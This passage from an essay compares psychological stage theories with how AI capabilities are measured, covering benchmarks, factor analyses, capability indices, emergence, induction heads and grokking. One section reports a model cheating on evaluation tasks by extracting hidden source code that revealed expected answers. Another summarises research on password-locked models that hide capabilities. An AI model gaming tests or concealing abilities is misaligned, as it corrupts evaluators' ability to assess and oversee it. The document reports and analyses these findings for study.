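The researchers then applied their method to EEG data that another laboratory had collected with a version of Sternberg's task. Eighteen people memorised two, four or six letters and judged whether a test letter was among them. They took 621, 667 and 719 ms on average, or about 25 ms more for each extra letter.

Sternberg's theory and the ACT-R model both implied four peaks, and therefore five stages, and that a longer list should lengthen the third stage. Four peaks fit the data best, though only slightly better than three or five. But longer lists mainly lengthened the fourth stage, which the researchers had expected to be the decision. For 13 of the 18 people, allowing the fourth stage to vary predicted the data better than allowing the third to vary, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Anderson and colleagues proposed that the decision stage might include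 comparisons like Sternberg's. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a new test.

The scalp patterns are better evidence. The last three peaks in the letter task resembled the second, fourth and fifth peaks in the word task, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.90, although the people, materials and equipment were different. The first peaks matched poorly. The final stage was about 80 ms longer in the letter task, where people answered with both hands and so could not prepare the responding hand in advance, as they could in the word task. This supports the old worry about pure insertion, because changing the choice people face can also change how they prepare the movement.

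### The number of stages

For the word task, Anderson and colleagues chose the number of peaks by testing how well the model predicted each of the 20 people after being fitted to the other 19. Five peaks predicted 17 of the 20 people better than any smaller number did, but six peaks predicted 15 of the 20 better than five did. The researchers still preferred five, partly because a five-peak model based on ACT-R needed fewer assumptions about timing and did about as well as the six-peak model. They also noticed that the sixth peak fell in a period when the signal stayed high instead of returning to zero, so it might have been compensating for a false assumption in the model.

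Their reasons are sensible, but the EEG alone did not determine the number of stages. *Thalamic bursts modulate cortical synchrony locally to switch between states* reports five stages, not six, for people deciding whether they had learned a pair of words, based on magnetic recordings of brain activity from 18 people. In 2015 Borst and Anderson had analysed the EEG data from the word task under a different assumption, that a stage is a period with a constant pattern of activity. They found six such periods for familiar words but discounted one, which was very brief and appeared regularly in only 8 of the 20 people. The two EEG analyses gave similar accounts of the task, and Anderson and colleagues admitted that it is difficult to tell statistically which assumption is right.

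Researchers can check such methods on cases where they already know the answer. In *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019) applied a related method to brain scans from a task with known boundaries between its parts, and accurately located those boundaries. This result is a good reason to trust the method for long, clearly separate parts of a task, but a weaker one for mental steps that last a tenth of a second.

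### Recent work

Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, generalised the approach into a method called hidden multivariate pattern analysis. It looks for a sequence of events, each with a scalp pattern that stays the same across trials but a timing that varies. In simulations it worked even when the signal was weak compared with the noise, as it usually is in EEG. In *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* (2025), the same researchers applied it to people making decisions, treating the number of events as unknown instead of taking it from a theory.

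The method still requires the events to happen in sequence. In the experiment reported in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (2026), people did two tasks, and the second began either shortly or 1,200 ms after the first. The researchers fitted the model only to trials with the long delay. On those trials, people had almost always finished the first task before the second began, since 95 per cent of their responses to the first came within 840 ms. With the short delay, steps from the two tasks could overlap, so the events might not occur in the sequence that the model requires.

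This limitation matters for McClelland's argument. A researcher who fits models with three, four and five events learns which of them predicts the recordings best, but not whether a model with overlapping processes would predict them better. Her results might still be useful if the processes did overlap, because the peaks could mark when each process begins to have a strong effect.

### Is this independent measurement?

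EEG provides a partly independent measure of hidden stages. It records voltages on the scalp, so a psychologist who says that someone answered slowly because retrieval took longer can now support this with evidence other than the slow answer. But she still infers the retrieval stage from a latent variable model, which uses the time of the response to mark where the last stage ends. The peaks also explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in the EEG, according to the researchers' simulations. On a single trial, the estimated time of a peak could be wrong by 100 ms or more, although the errors largely cancelled out over thousands of trials.

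Psychologists studying reaction times had several advantages over Piaget. Each person in the word experiment did about 1,040 trials, so researchers could see how that person's stages varied, whereas a child learns only once that pouring water into a different glass doesn't change the amount. Experimenters could also lengthen a list or blur a digit, then undo the change on the next trial. They changed the task and not the stage itself, so this falls short of Hacking's test for electrons, but Piaget had no comparable way to lengthen or shorten a stage.

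Most importantly, researchers could look for the same brain pattern in individual trials and in another laboratory's data, whereas Epstein's brain-growth spurts matched Piaget's stages only in the average age at which each began.

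## Do AI test scores reveal a capability behind the performance?

AI researchers usually test a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report the score as if it were the capability. For example, if a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they credit it with mathematical reasoning. Psychologists similarly infer a child's stage from her answers. But AI researchers can easily repeat a test with small changes in procedure, and when they do, the same model sometimes gets very different scores.

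### One model, several scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives a model software tasks of different lengths to estimate its "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

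| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

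ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this harness even when its reasoning setting was "none".

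A strict operationist would not find these results puzzling. On that view, METR's three rules define three quantities, ARC Prize's two harnesses define two, and there is no further question about which number is correct. ARC Prize partly agrees, since it sees the harnesses as ways to answer different questions and plans to publish both scores with labels. Naming the procedure also prevents mistakes. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. The fair comparison was between Sol's score and the 62.7 per cent that Astra scored on the Standard harness.

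But an operationist has trouble making sense of METR's verdict that none of the numbers robustly measures the model's capabilities, because it implies that those capabilities are something other than the numbers. METR also used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Daniell reasoned similarly when he used the melting of silver to reject Wedgwood's temperatures.

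A realist about capabilities can accept METR's verdict but has to say which capability a score is supposed to measure. Finding the hidden answer takes a different skill from writing the program that the task called for. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness tests how well a model decides what to write down as well as how well it learns a game. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do both. The other score measures how well Astra learns games when it can remember its own reasoning.

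### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a definition that separates a capability from any one score. On their view, a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in a similar way. Saying that someone can swim roughly means that she would swim if she tried.

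It is unclear whether a language model can try to do anything in the ordinary sense. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when task-relevant features of the input change, and stays the same when only irrelevant features change.

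Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when the user replaces 23 with 24, and the same answer when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". If the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question, it will get 23 + 34 right but still say 57 after the change to 24, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

The vision-language models that leaned towards "the same" on the conservation tasks failed this kind of test too. In another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a man correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised the labels of these particular vases. A language model may likewise have memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data. A researcher can check by testing it on new questions.

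This definition resembles the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, what she actually says. Performance also depends on things like distraction and memory. Kevin might be an expert on vases and still make mistakes in bad light. Similarly, a model may fail on a confusing prompt when it would succeed with a better one.

The distinction also helps explain why changes to a model or prompt have different effects. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help show the model which task to attempt, whereas telling it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it attempts the task. Training on human feedback can make a model attempt harmful tasks less often without removing its ability to do them.

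Some AI researchers define capability in a way that is closer to an intervening variable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as a model's "stable performance pattern across structured evaluation conditions". This is more cautious than relying on one score, because a single failure might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in how the software read the answer. But the definition describes the pattern without explaining what produces it.

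Harding and Sharadin's definition goes further because it covers conditions that nobody has tested. The claim that a model can add implies that it would also succeed on new sums, so the claim can be false even if every recorded answer is right. The claim still explains little about those answers. Saying that the model got a sum right because it can add rules out luck and memorisation, but doesn't explain how it adds. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

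### When a failed test may mean poor elicitation

In AI research, elicitation is the search for conditions in which a model shows what it can do. A model may fail a test because researchers have not elicited its capability well enough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score this way. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

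OpenAI wants its models to score well, so its account alone would be weak evidence. ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the general point that the harness can hide much of what a model can do. OpenAI also made a specific claim about which settings were wrong, and tested it by changing them.

Other claims about poor elicitation are harder to test. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, and no finite number of failed prompts can prove that they do not, so someone can always suggest that a better prompt would have worked.

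Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure also discards answers that do not count as attempts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sums right, refuses to answer 35 and gets 5 wrong. Discarding the refusals raises its success rate from 60 per cent to about 92 per cent (60/65). Discarding the five wrong answers as well, on the grounds that they were not serious attempts, raises it to 100 per cent. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin ask researchers to specify the test for attempts in advance. They also warn against confident claims about a model that attempts only a narrow range of the questions.

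The claim that a model has a capability but did not show it cannot be falsified if its defender can always propose new conditions to try, or treats every failure as evidence that the model was not trying. To make the claim testable, the defender could specify in advance which prompts, tools and amount of computing are allowed, and accept that the model lacks the capability, for practical purposes, if it still fails. A later success under those conditions would show that this conclusion was wrong.

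Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Harding and Sharadin think that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the model already had the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if researchers can elicit it by prompting or by steering (adjusting the model's internal activity), and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning on ten examples would probably have the capability on the first view but lack it on the second.

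Fine-tuning a model on ten examples could reveal an existing skill or teach it a simple new one. To tell which, a researcher could fine-tune the model on one kind of problem and test it on others that require the same skill. If the model improves on problems that the examples could hardly have taught it to solve, it probably had most of the skill already.

Researchers have tested elicitation methods on models whose hidden capabilities they already knew. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well on a task only if the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance without the password. A model that still fails after similar fine-tuning therefore probably lacks the skill. The evidence is not conclusive, because a capability hidden for some other reason might be harder to elicit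 than one the researchers hid themselves.

Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model that training has made incapable of ever trying to produce hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Carnap met a similar problem when he tried to define "soluble". Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

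### Factors in benchmark scores

Researchers can analyse the scores of many models on many benchmarks with the statistical methods that Spearman introduced for schoolchildren, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning.

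David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested 591 models on 12 tests in a larger 2024 study. They found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A general factor accounted for much of this, together with a narrower factor covering knowledge, reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor represented something like intelligence or only what the models had learned.

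Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the test scores of about 100 public models using principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation as possible. A few components accounted for nearly all the variation. Within a family of similar models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of computation used to train them.

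These studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included direct tests of next-word prediction, and these tended to load on a factor of their own. A study without such tests could not have found that factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between Burnell and colleagues' three factors and the single factor in Ilić's earlier work as an example of what happens when tests are not diverse enough. Twenty-nine models is also a very small sample for factor analysis.

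Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, treating time as a separate dimension of the data. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities. A model could therefore do many tasks without there being a general factor, if its skill at one task did not predict its skill at the others.

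### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single capability score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, needed a way to compare models from different years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

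score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and steepness 1, the equation predicts scores of about 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 3 and steepness 4, it predicts 0.4 per cent for GPT-4 and about 20 per cent for GPT-5. The same difference in capability can therefore produce score gaps of different sizes on different benchmarks.

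The equation also lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. If one model took only an easy benchmark and another took only a hard one, a third model that took both can help show how much harder the second benchmark is. With enough overlaps, a computer can find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

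The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

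Ho and colleagues used a single number to describe a model's capabilities, for simplicity and to see whether it would work, though they do not believe one number can describe them fully. It worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required them to interpret images, while the opposite was true of some of Google's Gemini models.

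The index also agrees with METR's measurements. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, and the time horizon doubled with each rise of about 0.19 in capability. This agreement is less impressive than that among Perrin's values for Avogadro's number, because newer models do better on almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of progress should correlate. In addition, several of the index's benchmarks test programming, as METR's tasks do.

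The index depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the models. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, which could change the capability estimates even though no model had given a different answer. *Frontier Lag* adds that if a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest. Applied to ARC-AGI-3, this rule would choose Astra's 99.9 per cent. The rule makes sense if low scores usually come from poor elicitation, but the highest score may also come from luck or from a run in which the model cheated.

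Researchers can use such a number without believing that it measures a single property of the model. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the price of AI services, adjusted for improvements in quality. To do this, it estimates one capability number per model with a similar equation, which it describes as a way of combining scores. When a model's estimate is imprecise, the method moves it towards the average for models that first went on sale in the same month. A price index only needs these estimates to give sensible averages, not to explain any model's answers.

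### Why benchmark scores rise together

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham considers whether the success of a single number means that AI models have a single general ability. He applied principal component analysis to Epoch's data and found that the first component accounted for about half the variation, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

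Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each because customers want all of them. He regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on coding, and without extra work on mathematics its models did not become exceptional at it.

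Correlations between benchmark scores cannot settle whether a shared capability lies behind them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Suppose coding and mathematics are separate skills, but each correlates 0.82 with training compute. Even if they have nothing else in common, they will correlate about 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67 with each other. Fischer's result with shoe size had the same structure, with age in place of compute.

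Epoch AI notes that correlations between benchmark scores are also higher when the data cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Models from 2026 will outscore GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, whether or not the benchmarks share an underlying ability. Comparing models released in the same month and trained with similar amounts of compute would be a better test of whether they do.

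Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few others, so a sample of 591 models contains less independent evidence than a sample of 591 unrelated people. If the developers of one popular model trained it on a lot of mathematics and code, its many descendants will tend to be good at both. This could make mathematics and coding scores correlate even if learning mathematics does not help a model write code.

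Kearns tried to separate capability from size in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of AI benchmark scores. He argues that an ordinary factor model often finds a dominant factor that is mainly a proxy for an AI model's number of parameters, its adjustable internal values. In his own statistical model, size affects several capabilities, which affect the scores, with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, his model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. His model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

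A general ability could still exist even though the dominant factor disappears. Larger models may do better on many tasks because size gives them a general ability. If so, statistically correcting for size would also remove much of that ability's effect on the scores. Similarly, if all children reached a general stage at exactly the same age, comparing only children of the same age would hide it.

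Experiments could help more than further correlations. A developer could train two models of the same size, give one extra practice at coding, and see whether that model also improved at mathematics. Psychologists cannot run an equally controlled experiment on children. But the extra code might contain some mathematics, so the training could improve both skills directly, which would make it a fat-handed intervention in Eronen's sense.

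Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results correlate with the general component. But outsiders do not know what the developers put in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark may measure something stable that is not the capability it is named after. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how developers defined what they claimed to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or luck with the questions. Developers often gave too little evidence that their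 benchmarks were valid, though the review does not show that most are invalid.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI researchers adopt a framework from the social sciences. It begins with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word such as "reasoning". Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build a test to fit it, and use the test to produce scores. Separating these steps helps people see where they disagree. For example, two people might agree that ARC Prize scored Astra correctly with both harnesses, but disagree only about whether learning a game should include deciding which notes to keep.

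Lexin Zhou and colleagues took a more quantitative approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it requires. A language model then used the scales to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. Like Commons's Model of Hierarchical Complexity, this method describes a task's difficulty without using anyone's results on it.

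The ratings showed that some benchmarks test more than their names suggest. One based on civil service exams was supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also required specialised knowledge. A model that reasoned well could still fail them because it lacked that knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 15 models and estimated the level of each demand at which each model succeeds about half the time. They then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. Microsoft, which employed some of the researchers, reported an accuracy of about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks. That figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, predicting success every time would be 80 per cent accurate. The researchers found that their method predicted better than several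 alternatives that did not use the ratings, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

This is better evidence for a capability than a high score on one benchmark, because the predictions concern new questions and could have been wrong. But accurate predictions do not show that a model contains 18 separate abilities, one for each scale. The scales describe different demands of the questions, and a model might meet several of those demands with the same internal process.

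### Giving language models Kohlberg's dilemmas

Researchers have also given language models tests that psychologists designed to find a person's stage of moral development. In 2023 Kumar Tanmay, Aditi Khandelwal and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed from Kohlberg's theory. People read dilemmas like Kohlberg's and rank considerations about each one by importance. Each consideration represents a kind of moral reasoning. The main score measures how much weight a person gives to the considerations associated with Kohlberg's highest stages.

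GPT-4 scored about as high as a typical graduate student, and several other models scored like ordinary adults. But the models were inconsistent across dilemmas. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three models, including GPT-4, again in six languages. All three scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

If "GPT-4 is at a high moral stage" only summarises its rankings, we can infer from it how GPT-4 would probably rank the considerations in another English dilemma. It does not explain the rankings, and it may not predict them well in Swahili. A realist could reply that GPT-4 reasons equally well in every language but understands Swahili less well. This reply reasonably appeals to the distinction between competence and performance. To support it, the realist could test whether GPT-4's moral score improves when someone translates the Swahili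 dilemmas into English, and whether GPT-4 also does worse in Swahili on questions unrelated to morality.

The high scores have other possible explanations. GPT-4's training data very probably included discussions of Kohlberg's dilemmas and theory, so it may have learned which considerations sound most principled. Its developers also trained it to give answers that people approve of. Rest knew that people might choose statements because they sound lofty, so he included some that sound impressive but mean little. New dilemmas unlike the published ones would provide a further check.

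Kohlberg's theory also implies that a person at the third stage cannot reason at the fifth and has passed through the first two in order. These implications do not carry over to a language model, which learns from text by people at every stage. A user can ask it to answer as a frightened child or as a moral philosopher. If it can do both convincingly, the stage label describes only how it answers when nobody specifies a role, which is closer to a habit than to a limit on what it can do.

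The stage label would be more informative if it predicted what models do outside the test. Researchers could check, for example, whether models with higher moral scores cheat less on software tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Kohlberg's theory did not predict how people at a given stage would behave, so there is little reason to assume it would predict how models behave.

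## Do neural networks pass through hidden stages that can be measured from inside?

Researchers can record and change any number inside an artificial neural network at any point in its training. Psychologists cannot do this with a child, and EEG picks up only a small part of the brain's activity. If neural networks pass through hidden stages, researchers should be able to find them without relying on test scores.

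Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A language model has a low loss if it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training so that they can later test them and examine their internal workings.

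### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The debate about sudden changes in language models began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On an arithmetic test that included adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called such jumps phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as water freezing.

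In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of full success is the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | All ten steps right |
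|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy on each step from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds about 80. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 on each step would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to have no ability. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admitted is not true, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

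They tested their explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many digits of an answer were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

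Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noticed that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could be the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which have no steps to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from wrong to right.

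The models in both papers are now several generations old, and later work has supported parts of each paper. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that accuracy and two continuous measures all began to improve once a model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

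Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another reason the usual curves can mislead. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, separating the networks that could add the longer numbers from those that could not.

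The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could still see a sudden jump if one network happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed. There was also a real threshold, a minimum size at which highly successful networks first appeared, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. The researchers also found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They reset its final layers to random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies learned to answer with a letter, as required, and others scored close to zero. When they repeated this with a model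 three times as large, every copy learned the format. This is good evidence of two distinct outcomes, although answering with a letter is a modest capability.

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for the same two-cluster pattern in children's conservation scores. Unlike them, Zhao and colleagues could repeat one network's development hundreds of times. But researchers can't learn how any one network reached its cluster by looking only at finished networks. They have to follow the network through its training, just as psychologists have to follow a child.

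### Induction heads

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap widened abruptly early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before this, the probability the models assigned to the correct 500th token was less than 1.2 times the probability they assigned to the correct 50th. The ratio rose to about 1.5 and then stayed roughly constant.

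Olsson and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs of attention heads in different layers that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head in the pair records, at each token, which token came before it. When the model reaches a token that has appeared earlier in the text, the second head finds the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Olsson and colleagues called the second head an induction head.

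The mechanism explains some mistakes as well as successes. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a recurring name, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To find induction heads, the researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. During the repeat, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Heads with high scores appeared in the same period of training when in-context learning improved. Neither change happened in one-layer models, as we would expect if the mechanism needs two layers.

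The researchers then changed the networks' design so that a head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which made induction possible with a single layer. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from small models and tested the models without them. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

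This explains much more than saying that a model has entered an "in-context learning stage", because it describes what changed inside the network and how the change produces the behaviour. The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest ones and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also suggested that the models might just have learned to combine the work of different layers, a common cause that would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once.

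Later experiments on small networks support the original account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct link between the first layer's heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, so the finished network relied on the second layer's induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a simplified network to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly faster, so at least in that network, no other part had to develop first.

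Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, transferred attention patterns from later to earlier checkpoints of the same network. These patterns determine how much each attention head draws on each token. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. For each task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and made the checkpoint just before it use the later one's attention patterns. Changing 16 heads was enough to recover most of the missing ability.

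The earlier network therefore already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns. It might not have found the answer without borrowing them, because they directed it to the relevant tokens. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Klahr made the same point about psychologists who test children once a year.

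### Grokking

A network's behaviour sometimes changes long after its internal workings do. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

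Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

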